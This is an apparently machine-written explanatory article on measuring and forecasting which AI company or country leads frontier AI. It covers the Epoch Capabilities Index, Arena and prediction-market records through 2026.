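# Forecasting which company or country leads frontier AI

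## What does it mean to lead frontier AI, and how is the lead measured?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given date. Today these are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a few companies build them. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini, made by its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta (Llama and later Muse Spark) and xAI (Grok). Those in China include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi). Investors, governments and customers plan around guesses about which company will be ahead in six months or two years. Others bet on the answer in prediction markets, where a contract pays out if an event happens and its price gives a rough probability of that event.

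A forecast of who leads frontier AI must first define "lead", because two rankings that measure different work can put different models first and both be right. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading.

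A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. According to Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single benchmark score depends on the model, the version of the test, the prompts or software around the model, the computing budget for each answer, the judge, and the date. A model can rise or fall on a leaderboard because a factor other than the model changed, so a measure of the lead needs to specify more than the benchmark's name.

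The date matters because companies release models in bursts. In July 2026, four companies launched frontier models within eight days. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported three different companies in the top three places, within three points of each other, so even on one index there is no single answer to who led that month.

Who leads also depends on which models count. Companies test models internally before releasing them, and some are never released. Public rankings mostly cannot place these models. For example, the July 2026 table from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Google DeepMind's unreleased "AI co-mathematician" without a score. A company may in fact lead because of a model it has not released, but outsiders have no way to settle a bet on that. Even a released model may not be ranked immediately. Epoch requires results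 on at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a general score, so a model released on 29 December could easily be missing from a ranking on 31 December.

Determining which country leads requires assigning each company to a country, and that choice can change the result. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent company. An Epoch AI table covering models up to December 2025 ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first and listed its country as both the United Kingdom and the United States, so Britain shared the lead. The July 2026 table lists the same laboratory as American only, and under that classification Britain had never held the lead.

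### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch's attempt to measure general capability on a single scale. It exists because models reach near-perfect scores on benchmarks within a few years, sometimes within months, and researchers move on to harder ones. As a result, a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 have often never been tested on the same benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for combining the benchmarks.

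They give every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, for how sharply scores climb as capability rises. The predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. Far above that point every model gets nearly everything right, far below it nearly everything wrong, and in both regions the test says little about which model is better.

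This method can compare models that share no test. Suppose two benchmarks both have slope 2, and model B scores 50% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. The formula then places the harder test one unit above the easier one in difficulty. If model A scores 73% on the easier test only, and model C scores 27% on the harder test only, both come out half a unit above B, so their estimated capabilities are equal even though they never took the same test. With real data the slopes are also unknown, and one linking model would not be enough. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

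The scores have no natural units. The formula uses only the difference C − D, so you can add ten to every capability and difficulty, or stretch the scale and shrink the slopes to match, without changing the fit. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any steady rise in scores over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

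Two features of the index matter for forecasting. First, it fits models and benchmarks jointly, so adding new ones also shifts the scores of older models. Seven of the benchmarks that Epoch announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) on 8 July fed into the index. Second, it uses one number to represent everything a model can do. The argument for this is that benchmarks mostly agree on how models rank. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

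Models can still specialize despite that level of agreement, which is the basis for the argument that the ECI underrates Claude. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns left over after accounting for general capability. One dominant pattern explained about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker one separated models that are good at agentic tasks (operating a computer, working through a long job) but poor at vision and advanced math from models with the opposite profile. The five models highest on this second pattern were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. A single score hides that difference, so someone who wants an AI mainly for long software jobs would find Claude better than its ECI suggests.

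I don't think this is simply an error in the index. Combining different abilities into one number also hides Claude's weakness in vision from readers who care about vision.

The leftover pattern was also only borderline significant. Its practical size is easier to see in Epoch's separate math and software scores, which are comparable to its general index. In autumn 2026, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, while Claude led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. The correction was only a few points, but it changed which model ranked first.

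The index has other weaknesses that have less to do with Claude. Developers can tune models to well-known tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) do so more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers also report some of the scores themselves and may pick flattering ones, which is partly why Epoch runs its own tests. The index ranks Google's models, and Google DeepMind funded the research behind the method and employed two of the five authors. A high ECI also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI.

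### Arena and the Artificial Analysis index

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, asks people instead of marking answers. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply before learning which models wrote them. Arena then fits a rating R to each model so that the ratings explain the votes as well as possible. On the familiar chess-style scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

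1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead about 51%. It takes thousands of votes to distinguish 51% from an even split.

Voters like long answers with headings, bold type and bullet points, sometimes regardless of content. Arena's "style control" setting tries to remove this effect. It adds terms to the rating calculation for differences in length and formatting between the two answers, estimates from the votes how much those differences matter, and bases the rating on what remains. When Arena introduced the setting in August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose, while the smaller GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell. The correction is imperfect, since some answers are longer because they are more complete. The rankings with and without style control can have different leaders, so a forecasting question's resolution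 rule, the text that fixes how the question gets settled, has to specify which ranking to use.

Arena captures clarity, tone and helpfulness, which fixed tests mostly miss. It is weak on anything a visitor cannot check in a minute or two, such as a subtle error in a proof. Costa describes what it measures as "perceived comparative usefulness under a changing prompt population". The prompts change over time, so votes in 2026 reflect different questions from votes in 2023.

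The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. The company runs a chosen set of tests and combines the results into one score. Version 4.0, from January 2026, gave equal weight to agents, programming, scientific reasoning and a general category, as The Decoder, a technology news site, reported. The change of tests lowered the top score from 73 to 50, although no model had become worse. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the set again. It removed a science test that models had nearly mastered, added office work and the reading of long documents, and gave more weight to private questions that developers cannot train on. These changes keep the index close to practical work and make it harder to game, but scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, Kimi K3 scored 57 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 in November, but on different versions, so the matching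 scores do not show that the models are equally capable.

### A tie at the top

In Epoch AI's table of July 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29, with a 90% interval from 158.43 to 170.30. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, with an interval from 158.16 to 169.22. The gap is 0.29 points, and each interval is more than 11 points wide. With ranges this similar, the data give almost no reason to rank either model above the other, although overlapping intervals do not always mean a tie, because errors in the two scores may be correlated. Epoch AI ranks models by the central estimate and counts a model as the new leader if its score is higher by any amount, which it acknowledges is a limitation.

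The order changed between mid-June and September. In mid-June the news site ProPakistani reported Claude Fable 5 first, by one point. On 11 July the newsletter The Aggregate Digest (2026) listed a new leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By the time Epoch AI drew on the index on 1 September, Claude Fable 5 led again and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 161.06, was no longer a record-setter.

| ECI data from (2026) | First | Score | Second | Score |
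|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | Claude Fable 5 | 161 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 |
| July table | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | Claude Fable 5 | 161.00 |
| 11 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.61 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.01 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 |

Anyone who had bet on the leader's name over that summer could have won or lost on a routine update of the index.

### Score gaps, lags and two kinds of question

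A score gap is the difference in points between two models' scores on the same date. A lag is the time between the leader reaching a level and a follower reaching it. In the September data, the best Chinese model was Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. It scored 157.33, about five points below Claude Fable 5. The first model to score above 157.33 was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the lag was a little over four months.

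Converting a gap in points into a lag in time requires a rate of progress. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. Before that, it rose by about 6 points a year, and the same five-point gap would have meant a lag of about ten months. At the faster pace, the 0.29-point gap in the July tie equals about a week.

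Another advantage of a lag found by matching dates is that it needs only the order of the scores. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability, unlike the Celsius scale, has units of constant size, so a five-point gap at one level need not equal a five-point gap at another. Any bias in the tests still affects the lag.

Forecasting questions divide in a similar way. Some are about a particular event and have a name as the answer, such as "Which company will be first on the ECI on 31 December?", while others are about an aggregate and have a quantity as the answer, such as "How many months will the best Chinese model trail the best American one?" A tiny change in the scores can change the answer to the first question while barely affecting the answer to the second. Over the summer of 2026, the leader in the table above changed three times, while the top score moved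 by only a point and a half.

Aggregate scores are still not easy to forecast. Epoch's trend line implies that a record-setting model released on 31 December 2026 would score 169.91, with a 90% interval from 166.19 to 176.32. That interval spans about ten points, or about eight months of progress, and the forecast doesn't include which company would set the record. On 1 September the best score was nearly three points below the trend line.

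### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a company a 70% chance of leading scores 0.09 if it leads and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Calibration is a different virtue. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. A forecaster can be well calibrated without much insight, by knowing only how often leaders keep their place and nothing about the companies themselves.

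Forecasts therefore need to be compared with a baseline, such as the persistence forecast, which assumes that today's leader will still lead on the date in question. Suppose ten monthly questions ask whether the current leader will still be first a month later, and seven times it is. Persistence with full confidence is wrong three times and has an average Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Persistence at 70% averages 0.21. A forecaster who says 85% in the seven months when the leader stays first and 40% in the three when it doesn't averages 0.06. Only the improvement from 0.21 to 0.06 reflects knowledge of when the lead will change.

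For a lag, persistence means forecasting the same number of months next year as this year. The natural score is the forecast's error in months, or a Brier score on a threshold such as "more than four months".

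## How often has the lead changed hands?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the top model changed 17 times between March 2023 and September 2026, the top company changed nine times, and the top country never changed. How stable the lead looks therefore depends heavily on whether a forecaster tracks models, companies or countries.

In July 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch counted 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. Counting through its July table in order of release gives 16, with the same median. The index doesn't score models from before 2023, so an older model may have led for longer than GPT-4, although Epoch thinks this unlikely.

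According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead had "changed hands 17 times" since Claude 3 Opus arrived, but in nearly half of those cases OpenAI was replacing its own model.

### The leaders since March 2023

The table below lists every leader in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026. A model takes the lead if it scored higher than every model released before it, and it stays first until a later model beats its score. The table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead from 25 March 2025, when Google released the first experimental version. Epoch's September data give 31 March, but the earlier date matches Epoch's count of 98 days in the lead for o1.

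| First from | Model | Company | ECI score | Days first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.19 | 352 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.51 | 40 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.61 | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.80 | 38 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | 84 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.64 | 96 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.67 | 98 |
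| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.63 | 22 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.06 | 55 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.51 | 58 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 61 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.29 | 42 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.06 | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.07 | 56 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.22 | 28 |
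| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.55 | 49 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.71 | 47 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.48 | 84 by 1 Sep |

Nine of the 17 lead changes were between companies, and the other eight were within OpenAI. Two of those eight were minor, because o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro are stronger versions of o3 and GPT-5, and each beat its predecessor by less than half a point.

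OpenAI held first place on 80% of the 1,267 days up to 1 September, Anthropic on 16% and Google on 4%. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies never led. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI always regained the lead within three months. Its rivals' four earlier spells in the lead lasted 40, 84, 22 and 23 days, while OpenAI's spells after GPT-4 lasted 72, 194, 216 and 180. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June, Anthropic had gone almost 21 months without leading.

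The Decoder gives two possible explanations for GPT-4's long stay in the lead. GPT-4 may have been an unusually large advance that rivals needed a year to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since. The list fits a one-time increase in competition in early 2024 better than a steady increase. The median length of the 16 completed stays in the lead after GPT-4 is about 48 days in both the earlier and the later half. Leads were short in spring 2024, longer from that summer to the following March, then short again.

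Models that take the lead by a larger margin may keep it longer, but the evidence is thin. The two largest margins on the list, for o1-mini and o1, were more than six points each, and those models had the two longest stays in the lead after GPT-4. There is no obvious pattern among smaller margins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead by 1.2 points and kept it for 84 days, while Gemini 3 Pro took it by 2.8 points and lost it after 23.

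Some of these changes depend on very small differences in score. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.32 points, much less than the uncertainty in either score. The length of GPT-4's record lead also depends on a small gap. OpenAI's first GPT-4 Turbo, which Epoch dates to January 2024, scores only 0.21 points below GPT-4. If it had scored slightly above GPT-4, GPT-4's lead would have lasted 317 days, which would still be the longest by far.

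Epoch notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. A crude version of that test, requiring a new leader to win by at least one point, reduces the number of changes between companies from nine to six. Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5 no longer count as leaders, and OpenAI's first lead lasts from March 2023 to June 2024.

### The lead in autumn 2026

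The lead changed again after 1 September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place with a score of 166 in Lee's analysis. By 23 October, Epoch AI listed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as tied for first. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. On 11 November, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174.

The lead therefore passed from Anthropic to OpenAI and back, bringing the number of changes between companies since March 2023 to at least 11. The exact count is uncertain because the published scores are rounded and don't show which model was ahead in October.

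Claude Fable 5.2 appears to have taken the lead by six to eight points. The margin is uncertain because Epoch's scores shifted during the autumn, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in Lee's analysis and 166 on 23 October. Either margin would be similar to the jumps made by o1-mini and o1. Two cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but they suggest that seven weeks may be too low an estimate of how long this lead will last.

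### Arena's record

Models seem to lose first place faster on Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes. Arena analysed every model that had ranked first since mid-2023. According to Smith's report on the results for the news site Aigazine, the average leader stays first for about 35 days, drops out of the top five within five months, and leaves the top ten after around seven. By the time of the analysis, o1 had fallen to 56th and Claude 3 Opus to 139th.

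The 35 days are an average, and the comparable average on the ECI list is 52 days for completed stays in the lead after GPT-4. Part of the difference may be due to method. The ECI list is a reconstruction in which the lead can change only when a company releases a model, while new votes on a live leaderboard can also reorder models that have been out for weeks.

Smith expected models to hold the lead for even less time as 2026 went on. The ECI list doesn't support that prediction. GPT-5.3 Codex led for only 28 days, but the next two leaders lasted 49 and 47 days, and Claude Fable 5 had already led for 84 days by 1 September.

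Arena and the ECI can also rank different companies first for months at a time. In spring 2026, prediction markets that settled on Arena's ranking favoured Anthropic, while OpenAI led the ECI without a break from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026. The market prices are only indirect evidence of Arena's order, because they are forecasts of the ranking.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, it led Anthropic's best released model on the ECI, Claude Opus 4.7 (155.93), by 5.8 points, or about five months of progress at the recent rate. OpenAI's use of an expensive Pro version explains only part of that gap, since the ordinary GPT-5.5 was still 2.7 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7.

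The most likely explanation is that Arena's votes and the ECI's fixed tests measure different things. A forecast that Anthropic would lead in May 2026 could have been right on one and wrong on the other.

### Rankings of the past can change

Who led at the end of 2025 depends on when you check Epoch AI's scores. In the table published with Epoch's analysis of the gap between the United States and China, Gemini 3 Pro had 153.99 points and GPT-5.2 had 152.03, so Google was first. In the July 2026 table, GPT-5.2 has 153.75 and Gemini 3 Pro has 153.43, so OpenAI was first from 11 December.

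| Table | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the US–China analysis | 153.99 | 152.03 | no separate score |
| July 2026 | 153.43 | 153.75 | 154.72 |
| 1 September 2026 | 153.06 | 153.31 | 155.07 |

Part of the change comes from how the tables list the models. The older table has a single score for GPT-5.2 and its Pro version, while the later ones separate them, and the Pro version scores higher. But the ordinary GPT-5.2 also overtook Gemini 3 Pro, gaining 1.7 points while Gemini 3 Pro lost 0.6. Both shifts are well within Epoch's margins of error for the two models.

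A question asking which company led the ECI on 31 December 2025 would have resolved to Google if settled from the older table, but to OpenAI if settled six months later. Google's second spell in the lead lasted 23 days on the September data, but on the older scores GPT-5.2 did not end it.

Epoch says these fluctuations are rarely large enough to change the rankings significantly. That is probably true of the rankings as a whole, but a shift of half a point can be enough to decide a bet on first place.

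Revisions can come from changes to the statistics as well as from new benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index that gives better-founded estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. These comparisons could help forecasters if a question counted a new leader only when the data made it, say, 90% likely to be the better model. Routine updates would then change the leader less often, but more dates would have no clear leader.

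Revisions also hide lead changes that people saw as they happened. The published leader changed three times between mid-June and September 2026, but the September list shows Claude Fable 5 in front throughout. Before 2025, no live ranking existed because researchers had not yet published the method behind the index, so a forecaster in 2024 could not have checked a view about the best model against these scores.

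### How often was a persistence forecast right?

The list of leaders can be used to test the persistence forecast on every day from 14 March 2023, by checking whether that day's leader was also first 30, 91, 182 and 365 days later. The results below use the scores as of 1 September 2026 and stop at that date, because Epoch's autumn reports don't give the exact date each lead began.

| Forecast | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
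|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 60% | 23% | 16% | 0% |
| Same company | 81% | 67% | 64% | 59% |
| Same company, starting from Claude 3 Opus | 76% | 58% | 62% | 53% |
| Same company, if a new leader must win by a point | 88% | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| Always OpenAI | 80% | 78% | 77% | 73% |
| Same country | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Forecasts that a particular model would stay first were unreliable beyond a few weeks, and no model stayed first for a year. Arena's summary doesn't include enough dates to run the same test. If Arena's leaders lost first place at random after an average of 35 days, the same model would still be first about 42% of the time after one month and about 7% of the time after three months.

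Companies kept the lead much longer than individual models did, but knowing the current leader still helped little in forecasting who would lead a year later. The leading company was also first a year later 59% of the time. A forecaster who knew that rate in advance and always gave a 59% probability would have had a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. For forecasts one month ahead, always saying 81% would have scored 0.16.

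The forecasts' success rate falls sharply between horizons of one month and three months, then levels off because OpenAI kept regaining the lead. A forecast could therefore be wrong at three months and right at six, even though the forecaster had learned nothing new. Some year-ahead forecasts named Anthropic or Google, but every correct one named OpenAI.

For the same reason, a forecaster who named OpenAI every day would have beaten persistence at three months and beyond. Adopting that rule now would be a mistake. It looks good because we know which company led for most of the period, and it was failing by 11 November 2026, when Anthropic led. For that date, a persistence forecast made three months earlier correctly predicted Anthropic, while those made six or twelve months earlier predicted OpenAI.

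The percentages also look more precise than they are. They come from more than a thousand daily forecasts, but those forecasts overlap heavily and depend on only nine changes of company. At a range of one year, the result can depend on the starting date. Someone who predicted on 1 September in 2023, 2024 and 2025 that the current leader would still be leading a year later would have been wrong all three times, but the same prediction on 1 January in 2024 and 2025 would have been right both times.

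The treatment of near-ties matters about as much. The one-point rule raises the year-ahead success rate for companies from 59% to 74%, with the same models and scores.

Forecasting that the leading country will keep its lead has never been wrong. Epoch found in its US–China analysis that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and this was still true on 11 November 2026. All 18 models on the list come from American companies, as do GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. China has never led on this index. If Google DeepMind's models also counted as British, Britain would have shared the lead for 45 days.

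An unbroken American lead of less than four years doesn't justify near-certainty that it will continue. If another country had had a 20% chance of taking the lead each year, the United States would still have kept it from March 2023 to November 2026 about 44% of the time. The record is better evidence against frequent changes of country than against a single change. To judge how likely a single change is, a forecaster also needs to know how far behind the closest challenger is and whether that gap is shrinking.

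## How well have prediction markets picked the leading company?

Prediction markets have usually picked the right AI company a few weeks ahead, but have done poorly several months ahead. In late December 2025, traders on Polymarket, one of the two main exchanges, gave Google a 74% chance of having the best AI model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance at the end of June. Anthropic won both times. A week before a deadline, traders typically gave the favourite at least a 97% chance and it won, but by then anyone could look up which company was in first place.

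Polymarket's monthly contracts on the leading AI company from August 2025 to October 2026 drew about $202 million in total, according to the figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026).

### What the contracts pay for

A winning share in one of these contracts pays $1, so a price of 74 cents means a probability of about 74%. Polymarket and its rival Kalshi both use Arena's text leaderboard, with style control off, to decide what counts as "best", so a model that wins votes through length and neat formatting keeps that advantage. Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of March?* shows that Polymarket also offered a version with style control on for March 2026.

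Polymarket's monthly contract pays out on the company whose model ranks first at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month. Kalshi's is about individual models and uses the ranking at 10 a.m., so a new leader that appears between the two checks could change Polymarket's result but not Kalshi's.

Whether a bet is on a company or a model matters more than the two hours. On 16 November 2026, Google had the top two models in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,526 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,522, a gap within the margin of error. If Argon had moved ahead, a bet on Google at Polymarket would still have won, while a bet on Carbon at Kalshi would have lost.

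Kalshi also doesn't list every model that could win. In July, September and October 2026, all of its listed models lost. Traders had exchanged $1.7 million in the July contract, and anyone who had bought every listed model would have lost their whole stake. Anthropic won that month on Polymarket. Kalshi's year-end contract avoids most of this problem by listing whole families of models, such as Claude and Gemini.

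Polymarket has changed its tie-break rules. Its rules for June 2026 broke ties in score by alphabetical order of company name, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, so Anthropic would have beaten Google, and Google would have beaten xAI. Arena shows scores as whole numbers, and they are often close. In IT之家's list of 23 November, only two points separated seventh place from tenth. Polymarket's newer rules, given in Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, use Arena's rank first, then the unrounded score, then alphabetical order. Kalshi breaks ties by score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release date.

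Precise rules prevent most arguments over meaning, and the exchanges have procedures for settling the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that a staff member decides at Kalshi, while Polymarket relies on a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners.

Neither procedure helps much if the source is wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town, which used an institute's map as its source. A few hours before settlement, the map changed to show the town as captured. Polymarket paid out, and the institute later said the change was unapproved. A contract that depends on one leaderboard at one minute of the day is vulnerable to the same kind of error.

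### The contract for the end of 2025

In November 2024, Kalshi opened a contract on which company would have the best model at the end of 2025. Kubinec's *Prediction markets* follows the prices over the next 13 months. OpenAI was the clear favourite at first. In March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, xAI rose to 35% for two weeks and passed both OpenAI and Google. Google then moved ahead, months before it released Gemini 3 in November. That release pushed Google's price above 91%, and Google won.

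xAI led in March at 35%, so Google's price was below 35%, and a forecast at that price has a Brier score above 0.42. The later 91% price scores less than 0.01, but most of the uncertainty had gone by then, because the deadline was only about six weeks away and Google had already won Polymarket's August, September and October contracts with an older model.

xAI's brief rise is an early example of a habit that the 2026 prices also show. Traders made the company with the newest strong model the favourite for a distant date, even though its rivals had time for several releases of their own. On the ECI, the leading company changed four times between mid-March and the end of 2025.

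### How Google lost March and June 2026

Google had won four monthly contracts in a row, and was about to win a fifth, when Polymarket's traders gave it a 74% chance of winning in March and a 65% chance in June. It lost both, so the forecasts had Brier scores of 0.55 and 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always saying 50%.

The cause was Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, a date given by Octagon AI, a service that compares its own forecasts with Kalshi's prices. Kalshi's results show that either Opus 4.6 or the version of it that reasons at length before answering was first at the end of every month from February to June.

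The March forecast had become worse in the meantime. A copy of Polymarket's page *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* from about 12 January has Google at 79%, xAI at 10.3%, OpenAI at 5.5% and Anthropic at 3.6%. The squared errors for all the companies add up to 1.57, where 2 is the worst possible score. Giving those four companies 25% each would have scored 0.75.

The misses in March and June are weaker evidence against the markets than they seem. If 74% was the right probability, Google would still lose about one time in four. One model also caused both misses, so they should count as little more than one. A forecaster who used the rates at which the leader on the ECI stayed first, 67% after three months and 64% after six, would have scored 0.45 and 0.41, slightly better than the traders. But nobody in December could have known those rates, which come from data up to September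 2026.

By 24 March the odds had reversed. PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026) reported that markets gave Anthropic a 97% chance of leading at the end of March. For June, Polymarket's odds were 56.7% for Anthropic, 28.0% for OpenAI, 26.5% for Google and 5.2% for xAI.

Those four prices add up to 116%, though only one company could win. Anthropic's unadjusted price scores 0.19. Scaling the four prices down to total 100% lowers Anthropic's chance to 49% and raises the score to 0.26, so whether this forecast beat a coin flip depends on whether you scale the prices. According to DeFi Rate, displayed prices can mislead because the last trade may be old and a new buyer may have to pay more.

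#### Thin trading

The early prices were based on little trading. By about 12 January, trades in the March contract totaled $253,521, less than 2% of the $16.2 million eventually traded. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) notes that both theory and practice suggest markets are more accurate when they have more bettors, so thin trading may partly explain Google's high price. It's hard to tell from this record because the most thinly traded prices are also the earliest, and early forecasts would probably be worse even in a busy market.

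Total trading volume is a poor guide to how much thought went into the favourite's price. In Polymarket's contract for the end of 2025, traders exchanged $8.7 million in shares on Microsoft and $4.1 million on Tencent, though neither had a realistic chance. They exchanged $4.2 million on Google, the winner, according to Polyguana's *Will Tencent have the top AI model on December 31?*. In the November contract, the largest sum went on the French company Mistral, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?*. A likely reason is that buying "No" on a hopeless company at 99.9 cents earns a tiny but almost certain profit. Such trades carry almost no information about who will win.

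#### Insiders

Employees of AI companies could in principle correct a bad market price. The lead changes when a company releases a model, and its staff know the release date and test results in advance.

Some evidence suggests that insiders do trade. The Information reported in December 2025 that four Polymarket accounts had together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Kubinec doubts that anyone with that kind of access would risk a job for a few thousand dollars. Astral Codex Ten describes a larger case that is harder to explain as luck, in which one trader got 22 of 23 questions about Google's search rankings right and made $1 million.

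Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading hurts other traders but should make prices more accurate. That is plausible for release dates, where one fact settles the question. Anthropic's price in January is evidence that insider trading did little to make the contract on the leading company more accurate. About three and a half weeks before Opus 4.6 came out, a share paying $1 if Anthropic led at the end of March cost 3.6 cents. At that price, $1,000 would have turned into almost $28,000, although an order of that size would have pushed the price up in such a thin market. Either nobody who knew the model's strength placed a large bet, or Anthropic's own staff did not expect it to top Arena.

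Insiders can also make a market less accurate if outsiders expect to lose to them and stay away. The Information reports that more companies are now making sure their bans on trading with confidential information also cover prediction markets.

### Fifteen months of settlements

The table below compares each month's winners on both exchanges, from DeFi Rate's data, with the company that led the ECI at the end of that month. The ECI column uses Epoch AI's scores from 1 September 2026, except for October, where it shows the tie that Epoch reported on 23 October.

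| End of | Polymarket winner | Kalshi winner | First on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI |
| Sep 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI |
| Oct 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI |
| Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Google |
| Dec 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI |
| Jan 2026 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI |
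| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | OpenAI |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | OpenAI |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | Anthropic |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic | No listed model | Anthropic |
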